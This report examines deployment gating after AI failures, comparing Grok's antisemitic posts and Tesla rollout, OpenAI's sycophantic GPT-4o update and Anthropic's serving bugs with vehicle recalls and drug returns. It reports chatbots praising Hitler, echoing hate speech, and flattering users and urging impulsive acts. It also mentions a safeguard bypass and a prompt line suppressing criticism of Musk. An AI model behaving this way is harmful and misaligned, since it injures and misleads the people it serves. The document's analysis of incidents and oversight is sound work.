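# Deployment gating after a public AI failure

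## What deployment gating is and why a public failure raises the question

Deployment gating means requiring a company to show stated evidence before it releases an AI system or widens its use. It matters most when a system has just failed in public and its maker still plans to put it in more places. On July 8, 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, froze its chatbot Grok's account on Musk's social network X after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in public posts, according to Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. Two days later Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla, promised Grok in Tesla's cars "next week at the latest", according to Transport Topics' *Musk Says Grok AI Is Coming to Tesla Vehicles by Next Week*. On July 12, xAI apologised and switched the account back on. Engadget's *Great, Grok is in cars now too* gives the same date for the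 first new Teslas to come with Grok.

Four days passed between the freezing of the account and the release in Tesla's cars. The question is what xAI and Tesla should have had to show before that release, even if showing it took longer than four days. Other makers face the same question with other machines. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced it in 2026 over its cars' return to freeways.

A *gate* is a decision point at which someone must produce specified evidence before a system is released or expanded. One example is a rule that no chatbot ships in a car until it has passed a fixed set of tests in that car. A *surface* is a setting through which people use a model. X and Tesla's voice assistant are both surfaces for Grok. *Expansion* means giving a system new surfaces, users, places or powers. Tesla would be expanding Grok if it added it to older cars through a software update.

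*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) traces a 2023 Italian case that illustrates the other terms. After a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. This was a *hold*, a stop on operation or expansion after a failure, whether the company chooses it or a regulator orders it. OpenAI then corrected several of the violations the authority had identified. Those corrections were the *remedy*, the change meant to remove the defect. ChatGPT's *return to service* in Italy came in spring 2023, while the authority's investigation was still open.

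A hold can also be partial. When xAI froze Grok's account on X, people could still talk to the chatbot in a private tab. A hold or remedy reported in the news is at first only an announcement. Popchanovska and colleagues, who sorted the reported responses in 6,893 incident records, warn that such a record does not establish that anyone carried out the response or that it worked.

### Model, product and surface

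The name "Grok" covers several things that can fail separately. The *model* is the set of trained weights, the numbers fixed by training. The *product* is the model plus the written instructions (the system prompt), filters that block certain outputs, and tools such as web search that a company adds to it. The *surface* is where a person uses the product, including conditions such as who is listening and what else the person is doing.

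A fault in a model's instructions can be simple and can be fixed without retraining the model. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out (Fortune, 2025).

The July failure was harder to assign to either the model or the system around it. In its apology, xAI blamed instructions, while Musk, on the same day, blamed "garbage" in the foundation model, in a post that Maginative reproduces. xAI had also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on July 9, according to PolitiFact, so the system that came back on Saturday differed somewhat from the one that had failed on Tuesday. The new system soon showed a fault in its tools. xAI explained, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, that when asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched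 the web and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". These accounts could all be true. *AI Safety* (2026) sorts incidents into model-level and system-level failures, but it treats the assigned level as the main location of a failure, not its only cause.

What a company has to prove depends on where the fault lies. If it lies in the model's weights, every surface that runs the model inherits it, and deleting a sentence from the system prompt may only make it rarer. The company has to show that a retrained model no longer has the fault, or that a filter catches it wherever the model runs. If the fault lies in the instructions, correcting it may take minutes, but the correction covers only the surfaces that use those instructions. Tesla's *Grok* page offers drivers a choice of personalities from "Storyteller" to "Unhinged", and a corrected prompt on X is weak evidence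 about any of them. A fault can also depend on the surface. On X, Grok answered inside threads of other people's posts. A conversation in a car has no such thread, so a failure that depends on one might be impossible there, but a car makes other failures possible that X never had.

The layers also change at different times. Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) reports that xAI began sending a new model, Grok V9-Medium, to Tesla's cars and X at the same time in June 2026. The surface looked the same to drivers, but any test results for the earlier model no longer described the model behind it.

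Researchers disagree about how much of AI safety depends on a model's weights. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question by looking at a model alone. For example, the text of a phishing email may be an ordinary deadline reminder, while the harm is in the linked web page, which the model never sees. A model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to toxic output and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual abuse material depicting children, are wrong however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements. It argues that some corrections belong in the model and others in the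 system or the context, and that it takes skill to tell which.

Grok's posts don't fit neatly into either position. Praise of Hitler is a failure in practically any deployment, and recognisable as one without context. But Grok's praise seems to have depended at least partly on instructions outside the weights, so a test of the model alone could have missed it.

Some measurements support that worry. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and concludes that tests through the direct programming interface cannot certify the system built on top. This would not surprise vehicle engineers. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes their tradition as "downstream" safety work, which assesses a machine in its context of use, with a stated road layout, speed limit and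 weather. It contrasts this with "upstream" work, which considers what a general model might do in any context, such as explain how to make a bomb. A chatbot built into a car needs both kinds of safety work.

### Reputation and reliability

The public learned from the July posts that Grok could fail badly, but not how often it did. *Reliability* is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions. *Reputation* is what people believe about that reliability, which they can overestimate or underestimate.

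The two come apart because of how failures reach the record. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three quantities. As a rough product:

recorded failures = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × share of failures reported

*Exposure* here is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. An invented chatbot that gives ten million replies a day and fails once in a million replies would fail ten times a day on average. If one failure in a hundred reaches a journalist, one appears in the public record every ten days. Halving either the failure rate or the share of failures that reach journalists would reduce that to one every twenty days.

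Some AI harms are much more likely to be reported than others. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise AI as its source, record it and pass it on, and a database then has to pick it up. Mengesha and colleagues give a shocking chatbot output that goes viral and a fatal driverless-car crash that a regulator investigates as examples of events likely to be recorded. Their example of an event likely to be missed is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the language. Slow harms are also under-reported. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a review of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour acute and alarming events, and that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces anything to report.

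A public failure may be one visible instance of a common fault, or a very rare accident that happened in public. Users may also have deliberately provoked it, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Twitter users baited Tay into racist and antisemitic statements in under a day, and Microsoft took it down. Musk's first account of Grok's July posts suggested a similar cause. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", a remark Marcus quotes in *Grok, fresh off its antisemitic turn, is being installed in Teslas*. Even if that fully explained the posts, a chatbot that strangers can steer into praising Hitler is unreliable on X, where such provocation is a normal part of use.

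Total harm from a system can rise even as the system becomes safer per use. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024, and 12 million in 2025, in which they sought support about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share that went wrong fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, rose from two to twelve, which would have led anyone counting them to conclude that chatbots were getting more dangerous.

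The estimate is uncertain because it extends OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbot. After allowing for their own uncertainty, the researchers gave only about 59% weight to the conclusion that harm per use fell as exposure grew. A deployment gate needs to account for the total as well as the rate, because 4 million conversations a year go wrong even if the rate is falling.

An absence of reported failures is as hard to interpret as a public failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that as AI becomes routine, individual incidents get less coverage and a growing share go unreported. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for a little-known toy maker than for xAI. A month without reported failures after a fix is evidence that the fix worked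 only if people used the system under the conditions that broke it and someone was checking the results.

### Restoring, expanding and entering a new surface

Bringing a system back after a public failure involves at least three separate decisions, and on July 12, 2025, xAI and Tesla acted on two of them.

Restoring a system to its previous use is the narrowest gating decision. When xAI reopened Grok's account on X, the relevant evidence concerned one known fault that had appeared on X, and the company could compare Grok's behaviour with a record of how it had behaved there before.

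Expanding the old use means serving more users, covering more cities or running for more hours. Faults then appear more often even if the system does not change, so a remedy that was good enough for a small service may not be good enough for a larger one. For example, a fault that occurs once in ten million replies will appear about every hundred days in a service that gives 100,000 replies a day, and about once a day in a service that gives ten million.

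An AI system on a new surface runs under different conditions from those in which its failure rate was measured. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a deployment assessed under restricted access may carry different risks with more powerful tools, different users or another institutional setting. Adding new powers on an existing surface raises a similar problem. Grok in Teslas, for example, gained the ability to place orders and manage calendars, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026).

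Tesla's decision to put Grok in its cars in July 2025 can reasonably be defended. That version was available only in the United States and could only answer questions. It could not set a destination, turn down the music or change the temperature. Offensive talk in a car reaches a few people, whereas a post on X can reach millions. The car may therefore have been the smaller step, but showing that requires evidence from the car, which the reopening of an account on X does not provide. Keeping the two decisions separate also protects companies, since a maker that cannot yet justify putting its model in a new product may still have good grounds to restore it in the old one.

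### Five questions for a gate

1. **What failed?** A useful answer names the layer and the conditions. "The chatbot misbehaved" would fit a bad line in a prompt and a bad training set equally well.

2. **Is it fixed?** xAI said it had removed the code responsible and "refactored the entire system". If Musk was right that the trouble also lay in the foundation model, changes to the surrounding code would have left that part where it was.

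3. **How do we know?** xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which developers customarily describe their safety tests, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that month. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the wider difficulty: when incident records stay inside the developer, outsiders cannot analyse what happened or hold anybody to account.

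4. **Does the answer hold in the new setting?** A remedy that works on X has to work again with the car's instructions, tools and passengers, and the car may need remedies for faults that X never revealed.

5. **Who decides?** In July 2025 Musk headed both the company that made the chatbot and the company that sold the car, and he announced the date himself. Narayanan and Kapoor see a problem with leaving the search for misuse to developers even where no such overlap exists. A developer that looks hard may find a danger it cannot prevent, and must then admit to releasing the product anyway, so it does better not to find out. They want third parties to lead that testing, with some caution about who funds them.

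## How recalls stop a product and let it return

For decades, US carmakers have followed a legal procedure called a *recall* after safety failures. The maker reports the defect to the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and fixes it at no charge to owners. Makers can often send software fixes over the air. Recall law already covers driving software, so it is the closest existing equivalent to a deployment gate after an AI failure. It requires companies to describe a fault in some detail, but mostly leaves checking whether the fix works until later.

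### The steps of a vehicle recall

A recall begins when the maker or, less often, NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. If NHTSA finds a defect and the maker refuses to act, a panel considers whether the agency should force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*. Forced recalls are rare, according to RecallCheck's *NHTSA Investigations*, a web page that republishes the agency's records.

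The maker then has five working days to file a report. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), the regulation usually called Part 573, lists what the report must contain. The first filing has to name the maker, identify the affected vehicles and describe the defect and its risk. The maker must explain how it decided which vehicles to include and how they differ from similar vehicles it left out. It must also estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect.

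The report must also include a chronology of the main events that led to the maker's decision, with a summary of the warranty claims and field reports and the dates the maker received them. The maker describes how it will remedy the defect and estimates when it will notify owners. If some details are not ready in the first five days, the maker can submit them within five working days of confirming them.

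xAI had no such duty when Grok praised Hitler on X. A comparable rule would have made the company explain, within about a week, why the fault did or did not extend to the Grok in Tesla's cars. It would also have had to disclose when the first complaints arrived.

Once a recall is under way, a dealer may not deliver an affected new vehicle to a buyer until the defect is fixed. This *stop-sale* rule does not prevent owners from driving their recalled cars, and federal law does not generally stop a dealer from selling a used car under recall. The rule also has little effect on a company such as Waymo, which keeps its cars and sells rides in them. A halt to driving has to come from the company or from another authority, such as California, which issues permits to driverless operators.

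After the remedy goes out, the maker files eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones on how many vehicles have received it.

### No prior approval and no proof of effect

NHTSA does not approve a remedy before the maker releases it, and the maker does not have to prove that the remedy works. Part 573 requires only a description of the remedy programme. When a vehicle fails a federal safety standard, the maker must also submit test results, but these come from the tests that revealed the failure.

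A maker can file a recall before it has a remedy. Waymo did so in May 2026 because its cars might drive into floodwater. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the recall and asked for an amended report describing the remedy. Waymo had meanwhile tightened its weather limits as an *interim restriction*, a limit on use meant to remove the hazard until there is a remedy.

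A decent argument for this arrangement is that people are already driving the defective vehicles when a maker files a recall, so every week a regulator spent checking the remedy would be another week of driving with a known fault. A mediocre remedy in January may prevent more crashes than a good one in June. But this argument applies only to vehicles already in use, and does not justify putting the same system into more vehicles before anyone knows whether the remedy works.

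### How NHTSA catches an inadequate remedy

If failures continue after a recall, NHTSA can open a *recall query*, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate and whether the recall covered enough vehicles. Of the ten investigations that NHTSA opened between October 23 and November 19, 2026, three were recall queries. One followed complaints from five Ford Maverick owners that their rear-view cameras still froze after a software update meant to fix the problem. Another examined Waymo's remedy for cars that passed stopped school buses, because most of the reported incidents happened after the remedy was in use.

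Tesla's Autopilot recall is the best-documented example for driving software. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's earlier investigation found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part (NHTSA, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). The agency began raising concerns with Tesla in October 2023. On December 12, Tesla filed a recall of an estimated 2,031,220 cars, conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

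NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the remedy, which had five parts:

- Tesla added an option to switch Autopilot on with a single pull. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off cruise control. The car then slows noticeably, and the driver learns that Autopilot is no longer steering.
- Away from highways, the software checked the driver's attention more strictly as the car approached traffic controls.
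- It also monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week.
- Tesla enlarged the text of its attention warnings and, on two models, moved them closer to the driver's line of sight.

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its original investigation because Tesla had recalled the cars, and opened a recall query to check whether the recall had worked. It already knew of 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. In nine, the car hit something or someone in its path; in six, it lost grip; and in five, the driver accidentally overrode the steering while cruise control stayed on.

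Those 20 crashes show that all three crash types still happened with the remedy installed. To tell whether these types of crash became rarer, one would also need to know how far people drove on Autopilot with the remedy. NHTSA asked Tesla for those distances, week by week, along with the distances driven on Autopilot without the remedy.

NHTSA's own tests provided more direct evidence. When its engineers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began. They also confirmed that a driver could turn the single-pull option on or off while driving. The option was off by default on cars already on the road, so owners who didn't turn it on went without that part of the remedy. Tesla had also released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, and NHTSA wanted to know why the recall didn't include them.

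The agency also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the single-pull option would prevent, and how it had tested the design on people. Under a deployment gate, reviewers would ask these questions before release. NHTSA asked them on May 6, 2024, nearly five months after the recall, when about 1.8 million cars already had the remedy.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 cars as remedied by the end of 2025, or 98.8% of those recalled. That would be a high completion rate for an ordinary recall, but it measures only whether the remedy was installed, so a remedy that had no effect could reach the same rate.

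Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who studies how people work with automation, told Fortune (2024) that once a system takes over the steering, drivers tend to rely on it too much and stop paying attention. A driver can watch the road and still be mentally "a million miles away". If Cummings is right, better warnings can help only to a limited extent, and Tesla should have restricted where drivers could use Autopilot. The recall made the attention checks stricter away from highways, but it did not block Autopilot there.

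Nearly two years after opening the Tesla query, NHTSA had not ruled on whether the remedy was adequate. RecallCheck's copy of the agency's list still marks the query as open. That copy dates from March 18, 2026, or later, because it shows as closed another Tesla investigation that ended that day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Nothing in the recall process barred Tesla from selling cars with Autopilot in the meantime.

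### Tysabri and a return under conditions

Drug regulators have more control over a product's return. In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a drug and to make major changes to its approved uses and warnings. A drug that comes back with new restrictions therefore needs FDA approval a second time.

Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, was taken off the market in 2005 and returned in 2006. The FDA had approved it in November 2004. On February 28, 2005, its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because two patients in trials had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare brain infection that often kills. Researchers then reviewed earlier trial records and found a third case, a patient with Crohn's disease whose doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour.

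Nobody could remove the risk, so researchers measured it. In a 2006 *New England Journal of Medicine* paper, Yousry and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and confirmed no further cases. They estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000. An FDA advisory committee discussed the evidence in public that March, and the FDA allowed sales to resume on June 5, 2006.

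The drug came back under a programme called TOUCH. Only enrolled doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could prescribe, supply or give it, and patients had to enrol too. Doctors were generally to use it without other drugs that affect the immune system. They had to reassess each patient three and six months after the first infusion, and every six months after that.

Monitoring patients after Tysabri's return proved necessary. Bloomgren and colleagues reported in the same journal that 212 of roughly 99,600 patients worldwide had confirmed PML by early 2012. That rate, 2.1 in 1,000, was about double the original estimate but within its range. There were enough cases by then to identify who was most at risk. The estimated risk was below 0.1 in 1,000 for patients without antibodies to the virus that causes PML, and about 11 in 1,000 for those who had the antibodies, had previously taken drugs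 that suppress the immune system, and had been on Tysabri for more than two years.

An AI company could copy much of this by limiting a restored chatbot to certain users, registering the businesses that deploy it and counting failures systematically. The comparison is limited, though, because Tysabri was the same molecule in 2012 as in 2004, so each year of use added to what doctors knew about it, whereas xAI replaced the model behind Grok in the same week that Grok failed.

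### The Galaxy Note 7 and its replacements

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 shows what can go wrong when a company replaces a suspect part before it fully understands the fault. Samsung launched the phone in August 2016 and halted sales on September 2, after batteries caught fire. On September 15 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about a million phones. Owners could choose a refund or a replacement phone with a different battery.

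On October 5 a replacement phone began smoking aboard a Southwest Airlines plane at the gate in Louisville. Other replacements caught fire within days, and Samsung ended production on October 11. The Commission expanded the recall to about 1.9 million phones, including the replacements, and the Department of Transportation banned the phone from aircraft.

Samsung then tested about 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. In January 2017 it announced that the original and replacement batteries, which came from different suppliers, had failed for different reasons. In the original batteries, the casing left too little room and bent a corner of an electrode. The replacements did not have that fault, but poor welding had left sharp points that could cause a short circuit.

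Unlike NHTSA, the Commission had agreed to the remedy in advance. That did not help much, because it agreed four months before Samsung learned from its tests what had caused the first fires.

For later phones, Samsung adopted an eight-point battery check that included X-rays, disassembly of sample batteries and a test simulating accelerated use. The Note 7 never went back on sale in the United States. In South Korea, Samsung sold refurbished units from July 2017 under a new name and with a smaller battery. It also used a software update to stop the battery from charging in phones that American owners had kept. The maker of an online chatbot can disable it in minutes because it controls the servers.

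### What applies to chatbots and assistants

AI law so far covers reporting a failure much more fully than resuming operation after one. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified when operation may resume.

The main European and US state rules compare as follows.

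| Law | Duty to report | Power to stop | Test for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and the widest disruptions (Article 73) | Providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system (Article 20); authorities can order this (Article 79) | No general test; a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment |
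| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, without undue delay | The European Commission can call for restriction, withdrawal or recall | None |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Dangerous products, and accidents causing death or serious harm to health | Authorities can order withdrawal or recall | No separate test; the product must be safe |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | None |
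| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents within 72 hours | None | None |

The EU's AI Act has the strongest provisions, which apply to high-risk systems. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the rules must act immediately. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a breach can set a deadline for correction, withdrawal or recall, normally no more than 15 working days. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system.

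The Act's closest equivalent to a test that a system must pass before returning to the market is the *conformity assessment*, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A provider must repeat it after substantially modifying the system, but a small correction may not count as substantial. And for many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

Most chatbots fall outside these rules because a general chatbot is not usually "high-risk". That legal category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and safety components of certain regulated products, though the Act leaves AI safety components in cars mainly to vehicle-approval law.

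The Act originally applied most high-risk duties from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. This also delays Article 20 and, in practice, Article 73, because Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems. Article 79 still applies from August 2, 2026, and covers any AI system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But an authority using it must find a breach of the Act, and the Act puts few requirements on an ordinary chatbot.

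For a product like Grok, the rules on general-purpose models may matter more. They have applied to new models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most capable. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later and can call for a model's withdrawal, which would affect every service that uses it. The General Product Safety Regulation, which applies to products sold since December 13, 2024, better fits a physical product such as a talking toy. Its coverage of software sold on its own is less clear.

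The American state laws are much narrower. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. Its "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries resulting from a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights. They also include harm from catastrophic risks, which the law defines by thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Grok's posts about Hitler would not have qualified. The RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Perez notes that state AI statutes impose duties such as reporting and disclosure but give no power to halt a system in operation.

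Public records give little indication of how well any duty to report will work. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, coded 480 AI incidents from 2020 to 2026 against European and US rules. They found no evidence of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough for Article 73. This doesn't show that companies broke the law, because the researchers relied on automated searches of incident reports and applied the Article to events from before it took effect. A company may also report to a regulator without the report becoming public. A clearer finding is that companies' internal monitoring had detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, and a duty to report does little good if the company doesn't notice the failure itself.

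The same study found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of incidents, usually after harm had occurred. Perez found that no one had stopped the system in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. In both samples, many systems kept running after a reported harm. Part of the gap is probably because Mumtaz and colleagues excluded malicious misuse and pure misinformation, where there may be no single product to withdraw. They also searched for words such as "recall" and "shutdown", which is a looser test than whether anyone had stopped the system.

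One recent hold ended with a conditional return, though no AI statute required it. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone demonstrated a way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages, ending with Fable 5's worldwide release on July 1. Perez describes this as a structured reopening, which existing AI rules almost entirely neglect. The government relied on export-control powers and never published its order, so other companies do not know what evidence would lift a future one.

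## Finding the cause of a failure and checking the correction

To show that it has corrected a fault, a company needs evidence linking the failure to a cause and the cause to the correction. The full proof has six steps.

1. Engineers reproduce the failure, using the same model version, instructions, tools and inputs. If they can't make the system fail, they can't later tell a successful correction from a fault that simply didn't appear that day.
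2. They identify the change or condition that caused it, usually by altering one thing at a time. In an *ablation*, they remove one part, such as a line of the instructions, and measure the difference. The evidence is stronger if the failure returns when they put the line back.
3. They predict what else that cause would produce, and look for it. An instruction that makes a chatbot echo racist posts should make it echo other kinds of abuse too. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong or incomplete.
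4. They correct the cause.
5. They test the corrected system on the original failures, and on varied cases that nobody used while designing the correction.
6. They run *regression tests*, which check whether the correction has broken something that used to work or caused harm elsewhere.

Three accounts that AI companies published in 2025 each cover part of this chain.

### xAI and the added instructions

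At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed code "upstream" of Grok's account on X. The change accidentally added old instructions to the ones Grok normally received, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff noticed bad replies the next morning. xAI switched the account off at about 3:13 p.m. that day, roughly 16 hours after the change.

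xAI said that it ran ablations and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

If that explanation is right, Grok should have behaved much worse in threads that already contained hateful posts than in neutral ones. xAI published no such comparison. Engadget reports that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. This fits the explanation less well, unless the hateful material came from elsewhere in the thread.

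xAI deleted the added instructions to correct the failures. A longer copy of the statement, on the web page *Groks instructies*, adds that xAI then re-ran the posts and threads that had triggered the failures, along with other tests of the whole system. It doesn't give the number of cases or any failure rates.

Another possible cause was a line xAI had added to Grok's public instructions on July 6, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that xAI removed the line on the night of July 8. Both that line and the July 7 change were therefore gone by the time Grok returned, so its better behaviour could not show which had caused the failure. The timing slightly favours xAI's account, because the worst posts followed the July 7 change, but the two sets of instructions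 may have worked together. xAI could have separated their effects by running the same threads four times: with both sets, with each alone and with neither.

The model itself was a third possible cause. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", but Morrow and Eadicicco reported in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that xAI's training decisions were the likely source. Giving the same instructions to a different model would have helped to settle the question. If that model had declined to praise Hitler, that would have been evidence that Grok's training was part of the cause.

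Outsiders could check little of xAI's explanation. Two months earlier, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). According to Gruber (2025), xAI's main reassurance after that episode was to publish its prompts. But Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the published history does not include the sentence about offending people. The public could therefore inspect the July 6 line, which xAI did not blame, but had to rely on xAI's account of the lines it did blame.

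xAI was still more open than most of its competitors. In a November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the nonprofit found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models. Publication only helps if it keeps up with the product, however. In September 2026, xAI's public code page gave November 18, 2025, as the date of the last update to its collection of prompts, although the company had since sent a new model to X and to Tesla's cars.

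### OpenAI and the over-flattering update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

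OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29 and attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. The developer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin" but compared the second explanation, published on May 2, to a good post-mortem of a service outage (Willison 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a *reward signal*, a score used in training to favour some replies over others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It presented this plausible explanation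 as an early assessment and reported no ablation, such as retraining the model without the added signal and measuring how much it flattered users.

OpenAI's account helps explain why its tests missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which test a model before release, generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and receive higher ratings in the test. The A/B test was therefore poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

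Some expert testers said the April update "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called that the wrong decision. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and said it would publish the known limitations of even small updates. The testers' concerns could have stopped the April update under the new rule, though OpenAI would still decide how much concern was enough.

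Users could see the flattery, but not the training data, reward signals or test results. OpenAI could restore the old version without proving the cause, because it already knew how that version behaved in use, but it would need to know the cause before trying the same improvements again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

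### Anthropic and three faults at once

From early August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the decline to three overlapping errors in the systems that run its Claude models, rather than in anything the models had learned.

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
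| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 | New routing rules from September 4 |
| Wrong settings on some servers | August 25 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on September 2 |
| An error in choosing the next word | August 26 | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12 |

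The third fault came from an earlier repair. Claude writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and picking from the more likely ones. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely word was sometimes missing from the choices, and they added a workaround. They later found that two parts of the calculation were using different numerical precision. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, so removing it exposed users to that error and made the service worse.

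The error was also hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too. That was sensible, since the rollback had little downside and failing to reproduce an intermittent fault is weak evidence that it is absent.

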